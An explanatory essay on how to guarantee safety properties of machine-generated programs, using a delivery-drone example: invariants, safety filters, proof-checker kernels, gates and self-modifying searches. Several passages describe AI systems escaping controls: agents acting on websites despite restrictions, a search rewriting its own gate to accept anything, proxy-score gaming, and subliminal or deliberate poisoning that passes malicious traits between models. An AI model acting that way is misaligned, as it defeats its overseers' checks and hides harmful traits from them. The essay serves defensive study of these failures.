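Language models have become good at guessing invariants. *LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asks a language model for small pieces of an invariant, combines them into candidate properties and tests each one with a solver. It keeps every property that passes, which makes later ones easier to prove because their proofs can rely on those already established. LimICE solved 349 of 367 problems with linear arithmetic, in 15.2 seconds on average, and 47 of 50 nonlinear ones. With a small seven-billion-parameter model, it still solved 326 of the linear problems and 32 of the nonlinear ones.

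Taheri and colleagues tried something similar with barrier certificates for 100 systems of up to eight variables. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, solved 41 with a single prompt and 90 when the researchers also gave it examples of similar problems and feedback from a solver. Nobody has to trust the language model in either method, because the solver rejects wrong guesses. The drone company could likewise have its search write an invariant alongside each new program, as long as the company itself decides which states count as unsafe.

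### Safety without progress

Invariants can rule out bad events, but they don't guarantee that anything good happens. A drone that never takes off keeps h ≥ 0 forever but never delivers its parcel. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, invariants are used to prove safety properties, whereas "the parcel eventually arrives" is a liveness property.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that combines the two. An office robot must visit two offices again and again, visit the break room at least once, and never enter the conference room while it is occupied. If the robot stays in the storage room where it starts, it satisfies the last requirement but neither of the others.

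To prove progress, an engineer needs a quantity that keeps falling as the system approaches its goal. If every step brings the drone at least 1 metre closer to its destination, a drone that starts 800 metres away arrives within 800 steps. Control engineers similarly use *Lyapunov functions*, which are zero at the goal, positive everywhere else and always decreasing as the system runs. Safety and progress can conflict, for example when the destination lies behind the wall. Ames and colleagues combine both conditions in one controller that may relax the progress condition but never the safety condition, so the drone would stop short of the wall even though this would delay the parcel.

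Mitsch and colleagues and Ishii also proved a weaker kind of liveness result, that at least one sequence of allowed commands reaches the goal. This means the safety rules are not too strict for the robot to reach its goal, but a particular program that obeys them might still leave the robot hovering in front of the wall and never get it there.

An invariant also rules out only the bad events that someone specified. Mitsch and colleagues discuss "passive safety", under which a robot is never moving when a collision happens. A robot could satisfy this by stopping in front of a vehicle that has no room to brake, so they also prove a stronger property, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid it. The drone company would similarly need an invariant for the battery, such as "the drone always has enough charge to reach a landing site".

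A promise of progress becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. If the parcel must arrive within 30 minutes, anyone can tell after 30 minutes whether the delivery has failed. The company could try to prove that the drone will meet the deadline with the invariant "the remaining distance is at most 10 metres per second times the remaining time". But a strong headwind can break that property whatever the program does. And if something blocks the route for long enough, no command preserves both this property and h ≥ 0, so the company has to decide in advance which one to give up.

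## Limiting what any output can do

The braking proof uses facts about the drone's brakes and none about the program that flies it. An engineer can get many other bounds without analysing the generating process, by restricting the channel through which its outputs act. As before, g(y) is what remains of output y after the restriction is applied. If every value g can take lies in a set B, then g(y) lies in B for every y, including outputs nobody has imagined.

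### Fixed limits

The simplest restriction is a *clamp*. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe it as a function that leaves an allowed command unchanged and moves any other command to the edge of the allowed range. For speeds of up to 12 metres per second in either direction, it is

g(u) = max(−12, min(12, u)).

If a program commands 400 metres per second, the motors receive 12, so the company no longer has to prove anything about the speeds its programs command.

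Permissions restrict the kinds of action a program can take. The flight computer's operating system can let a control program read four sensors and write to the motors, and reject every other request. A list of allowed actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a forbidden list doesn't block dangerous actions its author failed to anticipate. This is especially important for a search meant to find things nobody has thought of.

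*Grammar-constrained generation* limits a language model's output while the model is writing. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. Before the model chooses each token, software sets the probability of every token that could not lead to a valid text to zero. The drone company could write a grammar in which a program consists only of if–then rules and every speed is a whole number from 0 to 12. Every finished program would obey that grammar, however strange its strategy, but a program cut off by a length limit might not. If the grammar also allows addition, "fly at 12 + 12" is valid, so the company would still need the clamp.

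Caps on resources bound the total effect of many actions. A drone with a top airspeed of 12 metres per second and a battery that lasts at most 30 minutes can fly at most 21.6 kilometres through the air. If the wind never exceeds 5 metres per second, the drone can't reach an airport 31 kilometres away, whatever its program does. A prepaid account limits what the search can spend, and a timer can stop any simulation that uses too much computing. But each cap limits only what it applies to, so a cap of $200 per candidate program still lets 10,000 candidates spend $2 million.

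### One decision cycle of a safety filter

A fixed limit has to be strict enough for the worst situation. A drone that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 14.4 metres to stop from 12 m/s, so a fixed speed limit low enough for flight beside a wall would slow every delivery.

A *safety filter* makes the limit depend on the current state. A monitor checks each proposed command, and a fallback takes over when the check fails. In the *Simplex architecture*, the filter switches from an unverified advanced controller to a simpler one that engineers trust. A *shield* filters the actions of a program that learns by trial and error, usually with rules written in formal logic.

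The controller behind the filter may be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness while turning an F-16 in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A filter called Auto GCAS detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The filter had to predict the aircraft's path to do this, but not what the pilot would do.

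Suppose a new control program always proposes full acceleration, even towards a wall. Acceleration and braking are both limited to 5 m/s², and the filter makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The filter reads the distance to the wall, 13 metres, and the speed, 10 metres per second.
2. The program proposes to accelerate.
3. The filter applies the braking rule, which requires 12.05 metres at this speed.
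4. Because 13 is more than 12.05, the filter passes the command to the motors.

At the next decision, the drone is 11.98 metres from the wall and flying at 10.5 metres per second. Carrying out the proposal and then braking would take 13.18 metres, so the filter discards the proposal and brakes immediately. If the drone keeps braking, it stops 0.95 metres from the wall.

However, when the drone has slowed to 4 metres per second, it is 2.55 metres away and needs only 2.45, so the rule lets the program accelerate again. The program and the filter may then keep interrupting each other. Engineers call this *chatter*, and it can wear out the motors. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" filters, which avoid chatter by keeping control until a separate release condition is met, such as a clear path ahead.

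The rule is also stricter than it needs to be, because it assumes the program will accelerate. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that a *predictive* filter checks whether a safe escape would remain after the command the program actually proposed. If the drone is 11.5 metres away at 10 metres per second and the program proposes to hold its speed, the drone will need 11 metres, so a predictive filter accepts the command, while the simpler rule would reject it.

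Another type of filter replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. At 10 metres from the wall and 8 metres per second, the barrier condition required braking of at least 2.75 m/s². If the program's command is to hold speed, this filter brakes at 2.75 m/s² instead of 5. *FAITH* (2026) points out that the nearest safe command may do little to accomplish the task, and that if no safe command exists, the rule doesn't identify the least harmful command.

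### Why the bound covers every proposal

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define a perfect filter precisely. Let Ω be the largest set of safe states that some controller can keep the system inside forever, and let A(s) be the set of actions that are certain to keep it in Ω from state s. A perfect filter φ satisfies two conditions for every s in Ω:

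- φ(s, a) ∈ A(s) for every proposed action a.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A(s).

The first condition makes Ω an invariant for a system that starts in it, even if the unfiltered program would leave Ω immediately. The proof doesn't depend on how the program chose a, so it also covers a program that changes between steps.

A filter that always brakes also satisfies the first condition, at least when the danger is a wall ahead. The second condition protects performance. Oh and colleagues prove that if a learning algorithm finds the best policy with a perfect filter in place, the filtered policy does as well in the long run as the best safe policy. Any performance lost then comes only from giving up unsafe strategies. But few engineers know Ω exactly, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) says the method's main downside is that it needs some model of which actions are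 unsafe and when.

### What has to be true of the filter

The restriction has to cover every route by which an output can cause harm. A filter on motor commands doesn't limit a program that can switch off the filter or write directly to the motors. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases in which the company's AI agents acted on real websites despite restrictions. The filter must also keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee requires the monitor and the fallback to execute in every control cycle, so a crash of the operating system they share can void the guarantee.

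The fallback has to work from every state in which the filter may need it and end in a state where the system can stay. A drone can brake and land, while an aeroplane, which can't stop in the air, can circle at a safe height. Even a good manoeuvre can be dangerous if its inputs are wrong. Hobbs and colleagues explain that if the navigation unit failed, Auto GCAS might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground, so its designers made it not intervene when a system it depends on fails.

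Engineers don't always have to verify the fallback beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. A drone could do something similar by storing the last escape plan that passed the check and following it whenever a new plan fails.

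The monitor also needs accurate information about the state. As Lin and colleagues point out, the standard guarantee assumes that the controller has the true state, so the guarantee fails when perception is wrong. If a distance sensor can be wrong by 0.5 metres, the drone's filter should subtract 0.5 metres from every reading. The errors of a camera-based filter trained on examples may have no known bound. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, describes a simulated car whose learned model was trained without examples of the car entering one of two danger zones. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place if it drove into that zone, so a filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car drive in.

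### Varied plans, one small controller

*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) applied the idea to planners that can have millions of neurons, which makes them far too large to verify. One was a diffusion model, which produces a path by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

The researchers verified the controller that follows the planner's paths, rather than the planner itself. They trained this controller, which had at most 100 neurons and only 16 in several tests, to steer a vehicle along any path it received. They then ran reachability analysis on each path from the planner, and added the path to a library if the analysis proved that a vehicle following it would avoid all obstacles and reach the goal. During operation, the planner proposes a new path, and the vehicle follows the most similar one in the library.

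In a simulation of a quadcopter moving in a vertical plane, 78.5% of 126 paths from the diffusion planner were safe when the vehicle executed them directly, and 94.4% were safe with the tracking controller. For another type of planner, the figures were 68.5% and 81.5%. When a vision-language model drew paths for a simulated wheeled robot, only 16% of 50 trials were safe, even with the tracking controller. With the verified library, the researchers could certify every flight or drive from the same starting sets.

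The improvement to 100% comes partly from rejecting bad paths, so it doesn't mean that the planners got better, and it holds only for the modelled dynamics and disturbances. Still, the proof revealed a danger that testing could easily have missed. In one scenario, a million random simulations produced only seven collisions, while the computed set overlapped the obstacle at once. Nath and colleagues also tested a learned barrier function as a filter, but only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe, because its training had enforced the safety conditions only at sampled states.

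The system loses some of the planner's variety, but a larger library loses less. Suppose the planner has a probability p of drawing a path close enough to the one it now proposes, and that all such paths pass verification. Then the library contains one with probability at least 1 − α after

C ≥ ln(1/α)/p

draws. If p is 1%, 300 draws are enough for 95%. A path that the planner produces once in a million draws would need about three million, so the vehicle will rarely follow the planner's most original ideas. Each proof also takes time. For a quadcopter moving in three dimensions, one took 36 minutes.

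### What over-cautious filters cost

A filter that refuses too much can make a system useless. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured this with a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze containing a randomly placed block. A planner pushed the ball towards a goal. The filter checked five pushes at a time and braked the ball if it judged them unsafe.

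The planner worked from a *latent*, a short numerical summary of the camera images and the ball's motion. The researchers compared three filters. One read the planner's latent, another read a latent that they had also trained to predict danger, and the third read a separate latent trained only for safety. They set each filter to let through about 2% of dangerous actions. On recorded data, the filters refused 30%, 32% and 16% of safe actions respectively. They then ran each one with the planner:

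| Filter reads | Goals reached | Runs ending at a wall | Runs ending at the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| The planner's latent | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| The jointly trained latent | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| The separate safety latent | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The goal-reaching rate is out of the 109 runs in which the block didn't cut off the goal, and the collision rate is out of all 150 runs.

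The first two filters did badly because their latents contained little or no information about the block. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same pushes were safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent never distinguished the two scenes, so it could only accept the pushes in both or refuse them in both. The filter on the safety latent distinguished them in 86% of pairs.

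Mootz and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the share of safe actions a filter must refuse. They group similar latents and actions into cells and assume the filter makes one decision per cell. To stop every recorded danger, the filter must refuse every cell that contains one, including the safe actions in it. These cells held 96–97% of safe actions for the planner's latent and 44–46% for the safety latent. The filters in the experiment refused fewer safe actions because they could make different decisions within a cell and were allowed to miss 2% of dangers. That 2% was an average, and the filter on the planner's latent let through 15% of the dangers that the block caused.

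An overly cautious filter can also reduce safety if people switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false alarm from Auto GCAS would probably make pilots switch it off. Its designers therefore had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they decided that the system should normally wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash.

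### Allowed form, harmful content

A filter can work perfectly and still allow harm if its rules don't describe the harm. The bound g(y) ∈ B is useful in a safety argument only if B contains no outcome in H, the set of intolerable outcomes. Engineers often choose a set B because it is easy to check, such as the set of all valid programs or all commands on a list.

For example, every delivery drone needs a command to release its parcel. If a program releases a 2-kilogram parcel from 100 metres, it reaches the ground at about 44 metres per second, ignoring air resistance, with roughly 2,000 joules of energy. From 1 metre, the energy is about 20 joules. A rule that limits the release height therefore tracks the harm much better than a rule that the command must be on the list. But it doesn't restrict where the parcel lands, so the parcel could still fall on a railway line.

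Limits on single actions can also fail to prevent harm that comes from a combination of actions. A landing site may be safe for one drone, but if ten programs choose it at the same moment, the drones may collide. The company then needs a rule that covers all the drones together.

Text is harder to limit because its effects depend on what it means to the reader. Suppose the company lets a language model write messages to customers, and a grammar limits each one to a greeting and at most 200 characters. The grammar would allow "Your neighbours at number 12 are away until Friday". Even if the company restricted the model to ten messages that an employee had read, one of them might be "We found nobody at home", which is an ordinary thing to tell a customer but would also help a burglar. No limit on length or vocabulary can allow the message to one and block it to the other, because the words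 are identical. Checking form is enough only where form determines what people care about. In a mathematical proof, for example, a program can check every step without judging whether the theorem is interesting.

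## Properties that every product inherits from its process

Sometimes an engineer doesn't need a filter to check each product, because the process already gives every product the property she needs. She can rely on this *inherited property* even in products that nobody has thought of yet.

### Closure and structural induction

Suppose the drone company lets its search build speed rules, which tell a drone how fast to fly in metres per second, in only these ways:

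- write a constant from 0 to 12
- take the smaller or the larger of two existing rules
- take the average of two existing rules
- choose between two existing rules with a sensor test, such as "use A if an obstacle is within 20 metres, otherwise use B".

Every speed rule from this search gives a speed between 0 and 12. The search starts with constants in that range and combines rules by taking the smaller, the larger or the average of their two speeds, or by choosing one of them. If both speeds are between 0 and 12, the result is too. Since the search builds each rule in a finite number of these steps, the finished rule also gives a speed in that range.

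Mathematicians call this argument *structural induction*. Let M be the starting materials and R the set of construction rules. A set is *closed* under R if applying a rule to members of the set always gives another member. The products are the smallest set that contains M and is closed under R. To prove that all of them have a property P, it is enough to show that

m ∈ M ⇒ P(m), and

P(x₁) ∧ … ∧ P(xₖ) ⇒ P(r(x₁, …, xₖ)) for every rule r in R.

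If any products lacked P, one of them would have taken the fewest steps to build. It would not be in M, so some rule would have made it from products that took fewer steps. Those products would have P, and the rule preserves P, so this product would have P too, which is a contradiction. The test resembles the one for an invariant of a moving system, except that one step can combine several earlier products.

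The proof doesn't get longer as the number of products grows. With 13 whole-number constants and 100 sensor tests, the search can build about 31 billion speed rules in at most two layers of construction, and the argument above covers them all. But a single construction rule that can exceed the limit invalidates the proof. If the search may also add the outputs of two rules, it can add 7 and 8 to get 15, which is over the limit of 12. The company could instead allow a capped sum, min(12, A + B), which preserves the limit.

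### How a proof checker's kernel works

Mathematicians rely on this kind of induction when they check proofs by computer. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked, usually with a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The software used for this checking is called a *proof assistant*.

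Gordon, in *From LCF to HOL*, tells how Robin Milner built an early one, LCF, at Stanford in 1972. It stored whole proofs, which used up the computer's memory, and users couldn't easily add to its fixed set of proof commands. For the next version, at Edinburgh, Milner decided to store only the theorems and to protect them with a new programming language, ML. It works as follows:

1. A small part of the program, the *kernel*, contains the axioms as ready-made values of the type "theorem".
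2. The kernel also contains the rules of inference. Each rule is a function that takes existing theorems and returns a new one, or fails if it doesn't apply.
3. ML's type checker rejects any program that tries to create a theorem in another way.

The axioms are the starting materials, and the rules of inference are the construction rules. If the axioms are true and each rule preserves truth, every theorem is true.

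A kernel might have one axiom, "0 is even", and one rule, which goes from "n is even" to "n + 2 is even". To prove that 8 is even, a search program can work backwards through 6, 4 and 2 to 0, then apply the rule four times. Working backwards from 7, it reaches 1 and has no theorem to start from. The program could also guess at random or ask a language model what to try next. A bad method would waste time, but no method could make this kernel produce the theorem "7 is even".

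*LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle* (Paulson, 2012) quotes the promise in the preface to the 1979 book on Edinburgh LCF: "whatever complex procedures are defined—all values of type thm must be theorems". *Extensibility and LCF* explains that this guarantee allows ordinary users to add their own proof methods, because those methods can create theorems only by calling the kernel's rules.

Lean, the proof assistant behind many recent AI results, stores the full low-level proof so that other programs can recheck it. Stored proofs are attractive mainly because someone who distrusts a proof can write her own checker, as Paulson (2022) points out in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*. In Lean, a person or an AI writes a proof in a convenient language, and a component called the elaborator turns it into a *proof term*, which records every logical step. The kernel then checks whether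 those steps prove the stated theorem. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes the elaborator as "untrusted by design", because the kernel must reject a bad proof wherever it comes from.

### When a construction rule is wrong

The proof of inheritance fails if any rule doesn't preserve the property. Gordon gives an example from HOL, a proof assistant that grew out of LCF. Its first rules for introducing definitions seemed obviously correct, but two people independently noticed that one could define a constant and then prove it equal to both true and false. The developers added conditions to the rules, and Andrew Pitts wrote informal proofs that the amended rules could not cause a contradiction.

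Lean had a similar problem in July 2026, when it accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture published by Ramana Kumar. The conjecture says that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers N with 3N + 1, you always reach 1. According to de Moura, Lean's kernel failed to check some arguments in certain nested definitions, so it could accept a proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows. Nanoda, an independent checker, had a different bug, and a version one week out of date also accepted the proof. The developers pushed a fix an hour after someone reported a short example of the problem.

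Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that such kernels contain too much. With more work, developers could derive features such as recursive functions from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, where they cannot lead to contradictions. He also said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that OpenAI's Daniel Selsam had used an AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. That is good evidence for using a second checker, though the Collatz case shows that two checkers can fail on the same proof.

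Since October, Lean has also shipped with a kernel called con-leche, which comes with a proof of its own consistency. According to De Moura (2026), *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Anthropic's Claude models wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof rules out programming mistakes in this kernel's checking rules, assuming the set theory it uses is consistent. Bugs could remain in the compiler and in the *runtime*, the basic software that runs a compiled program. The developers therefore added a version written in another language, Rust, because it is unlikely to be affected by the same bugs.

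Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that people used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

### Types and memory safety

Programming languages can pass on properties in much the same way. Suppose a control program stores the last four distance readings, and a bug makes it try to read a seventh. In C, the program may read whatever is stored where the seventh reading would be. If it writes there instead, it may overwrite the drone's stored altitude. A program is *memory-safe* if it only reads and writes memory it is allowed to use.

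Languages such as Rust use checks before and during execution to guarantee that a program never performs an operation the language leaves undefined. The compiler gives each expression a type, such as "number" or "list of numbers", based on the types of its parts, and rejects the program if the parts don't fit together. Language designers usually prove two things about the programs that pass. *Progress* means that a program that hasn't finished can always take another step or stop with a defined error. *Preservation* means that each step keeps the types correct. By induction, the program never reaches an undefined operation. The compiler often can't determine how long a list will be, so the running program checks each position before using it and stops with an error if, for example, it is asked for the seventh of four readings.

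A language model could therefore write a Rust program in any style, and the company would know that the program was memory-safe if the compiler accepted it. However, programmers can mark passages as "unsafe", where they take over some of the responsibility from the compiler, and the guarantee then depends on those passages being correct. It also depends on the compiler and the runtime.

A fault below the level of the rules can be hard to spot. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows Lean marking a nonsensical short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. The kernel's logic was sound, but a low-level function for cutting up text mishandled a request for one byte at an extremely large position.

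Memory safety is also a narrow property. If the control program stops with an error in mid-air, it has not corrupted its memory, but the drone may still fall.

### Testing the finished product

The company's actual search has no such construction rules. A language model may rewrite any line of a program, and the simulator tests the result. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works similarly but tests programs with an automatic evaluator that the user provides.

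The products of such a system inherit only what the test establishes. Write V(y) = 1 if the gate accepts product y. Every accepted product has property P exactly when

V(y) = 1 ⇒ P(y) for every y the process can make.

AlphaEvolve discovered a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Anyone can prove that the method is correct for all such matrices by expanding its formulas. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, and its evaluator tested the rule in simulations of past workloads. Good results in those simulations are evidence, but not proof, of how the rule will perform on future workloads.

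Bad programs can also pass a test by luck. A drone program that collides on 1% of routes has about a 5% chance of flying 300 randomly chosen routes without a collision. If the search generates 1,000 programs like this, about 49 will pass.

Lean's kernel is also a gate, since it checks finished proofs. It can establish as much as LCF's construction rules because a proof term records every step in its construction, and the kernel checks each one. A control program normally has no such record.

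Construction rules limit what the search can express. The speed rules above, for example, can never set a drone's speed above 12 metres per second, even to escape a falling branch. A gate can accept programs from any source, but it has to examine each one, and it may have to reject some good ones. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate that always gives an answer can accept exactly the programs that are better than a given one. In a simple version, a program that outputs 1 is better than one that outputs 0. A candidate can run the gate on itself, then output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way.

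For safety, a gate can reject some good programs as long as it never accepts a dangerous one.

Moser and colleagues also show that a reliable gate becomes possible if the test has a time limit and the list of candidates is finite. The guarantee then covers only the score within the time limit, and a series of changes can raise that score every time while the true score falls. Suppose the company's simulator stops each flight after ten minutes and rewards distance, while the company really cares how far a drone can fly on one battery:

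| Program | Distance in the ten-minute test | Battery life | Distance on one battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at 8 m/s | 4.8 km | 30 minutes | 14.4 km |
| After one change, at 10 m/s | 6.0 km | 22 minutes | 13.2 km |
| After two changes, at 12 m/s | 7.2 km | 16 minutes | 11.5 km |

The gate correctly reports an improvement both times, but the company ends up with a drone that can't fly as far.

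### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, covering 372 problems. The release included both proofs that a kernel could check and proofs with no such support. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Errors can therefore pass from one result to others that depend on it, so a theorem inherits correctness from the results it uses only if those results are correct.

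None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, as Xena confirms. This is consistent with the code protecting against such errors, but it is weak evidence. All three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so a mistake in a randomly chosen manuscript would more likely than not have been in one without code anyway. The induction itself is a better reason to trust the kernel-checked theorems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) records that OpenAI had warned in its notes on the release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

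A paper can also have Lean code without having its main theorem checked. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. Its Lean code covers Corollary 5.4, which Xena calls an impressive achievement in itself, but not the full conjecture. The kernel's guarantee applies only to the statement in the code, and doesn't cover whether that statement means what mathematicians intended.

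Someone also has to run the checker. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He couldn't confirm that the code compiled until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Good averages and safe parts

An average describes a collection of products, and a single product need not resemble it. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 programs from the search fly a drone without hitting anything, and the remaining one flies it into every wall. The collection has an excellent average, but that doesn't protect a parcel on a drone running the bad program.

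The average does limit how common bad products can be. If harm h is never negative, then for any k > 0,

Pr(h ≥ k) ≤ E[h]/k.

By *Markov's inequality*, if the programs cause $10 of damage on average, at most 1% of them cause $1,000 or more. But this bound applies to a program drawn at random, and the company loads the one with the highest score. If the simulator rewards speed and leaves out some obstacles, a reckless program may score highest every evening.

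Safe parts can also add up to an unsafe whole. Suppose a drone's battery can safely deliver 1,000 watts. Its flight program uses at most 700 watts, and a program that heats the rotor blades in icy weather uses at most 400. Each stays within the limit, but together they can draw 1,100 watts, and the battery may shut down in flight. If w(x) is the greatest power that program x can draw, and x ∥ y means running x and y at the same time, then

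w(x) ≤ 1,000 and w(y) ≤ 1,000 do not imply w(x ∥ y) ≤ 1,000.

So programs that each stay within the limit can exceed it when they run together. The company can restore inheritance with a stricter construction rule that lets programs run together only if their maximum power draws total 1,000 watts or less. That rule would reject this pair, so to fly in icy weather, the company would have to limit the flight program to 600 watts.

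Other combinations have no simple total to check. One program might be able to read the drone's position records but not use the network, while another can use the network but not read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but if both can use the same temporary file, the first can copy the records into it and the second can send them out. To prevent this, the company would have to track where information can travel as well as what each program may do.

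### Traits that pass between models

Companies often train one language model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has written. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that harmless text can still produce a harmful student. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything but numbers and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

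The researchers got a similar result with a more worrying trait. They trained a teacher model on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. A student trained only on filtered numbers from this teacher gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of test questions, while students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose both begin with the same weights θ₀, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change εd to those weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJd, where J is the matrix that describes how outputs change with the weights. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this direction and the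 teacher's original change is

dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

So, to a first approximation, the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about. If the student and teacher start with different weights, the difference in their outputs no longer comes from d alone, and the argument fails.

Subliminal learning can be fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) found that it depends mainly on rare points in the text where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. Paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. But *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a deliberate attack based on the same effect that worked even after another model had paraphrased every training example. A filter on the training text establishes only a property of the text, so a developer who wants to know whether a student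 has a trait has to test the student.

### Which properties are inherited

| Property | Inherited? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A speed rule gives between 0 and 12 m/s | Yes | The constants are in range, and every allowed construction rule keeps the result in range |
| A theorem follows from the axioms | Yes, if the kernel is correct | Only the kernel's rules can create or approve a theorem |
| A program is memory-safe | Yes, if the unsafe passages, compiler and runtime are correct | The compiler checks how the parts fit, and the running program checks the rest |
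| A program has passed 300 simulated flights | Yes, for every accepted program | The gate tests exactly this |
| A program never collides on any route | No | A program can pass 300 flights and fail on another route |
| A program causes as little harm as the average program | No | Individual programs can be much worse than the average, and selection may favour them |
| Programs running together draw at most 1,000 watts | Only with a rule about their total | Each can be within the limit while the total exceeds it |
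| A student model is as harmless as its training text looks | No | Training can pass on traits that readers and filters cannot see in the text |

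## Keeping an invariant when the process rewrites itself

So far, the search could change its programs, but not the construction rules or gates that gave those programs their properties. Suppose the drone company now lets the search edit its own code, because a better search would find better programs. That code includes a gate that rejects any program without a call to the height limiter. While the gate was fixed, "every program in the archive calls the limiter" was an invariant. It no longer is, because the search could replace the gate with one that accepts everything. The twenty programs already in the archive would still call the limiter, but the next one added might not.

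The test for an invariant stays the same, because the search's code is part of its state. But the property must now describe the code as well as the archive. One candidate is "every program calls the limiter, and the gate rejects any program that doesn't and any new gate that is less strict". To preserve this property, each gate has to check that its replacement is at least as strict, which is much harder than checking whether a program contains a particular line.

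### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is useful. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of its life.
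2. The proof searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof.
3. It looks for a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
4. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. It therefore can't justify a rewrite that brings a small gain now if waiting would be worth more. This is why Schmidhuber calls the rewrites globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. Only six instructions can extend a proof, and none can add an incorrect theorem, so the searcher can try any method of proof, as a user of LCF can.

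The machine has to ignore every improvement whose benefit it can't prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements have no proof in its system, however much computing power it has. A real machine would also run out of time before proving many statements that do have proofs.

For a safety argument, it matters more that the proof is about utility. If the drone company's utility function rewarded fast deliveries regardless of height, the machine might correctly prove that removing the height limiter was useful. The company would have to put the limiter into the utility function, or require a second proof that the new code preserves the limiter.

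### The Löbian obstacle

A gate that approves a new gate has to reason about proofs that nobody has found yet. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the general problem of an agent that creates a successor, which then creates its own. The original agent needs some reason to trust that the later ones will keep similar goals. In a logical system, that trust would come from a proof that all of a successor's conclusions are true. The *Löbian obstacle* is the difficulty of obtaining such a proof.

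Suppose the current gate reasons in a formal system T and accepts a change only if T proves that the change is safe. The search proposes a faster gate that follows the same rule. To accept it, the current gate must prove that every change the new gate will accept is safe. It doesn't know which changes those will be, only that T will have proved each of them safe. So for every change c, it needs to prove in T that

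if T proves "c is safe", then c is safe.

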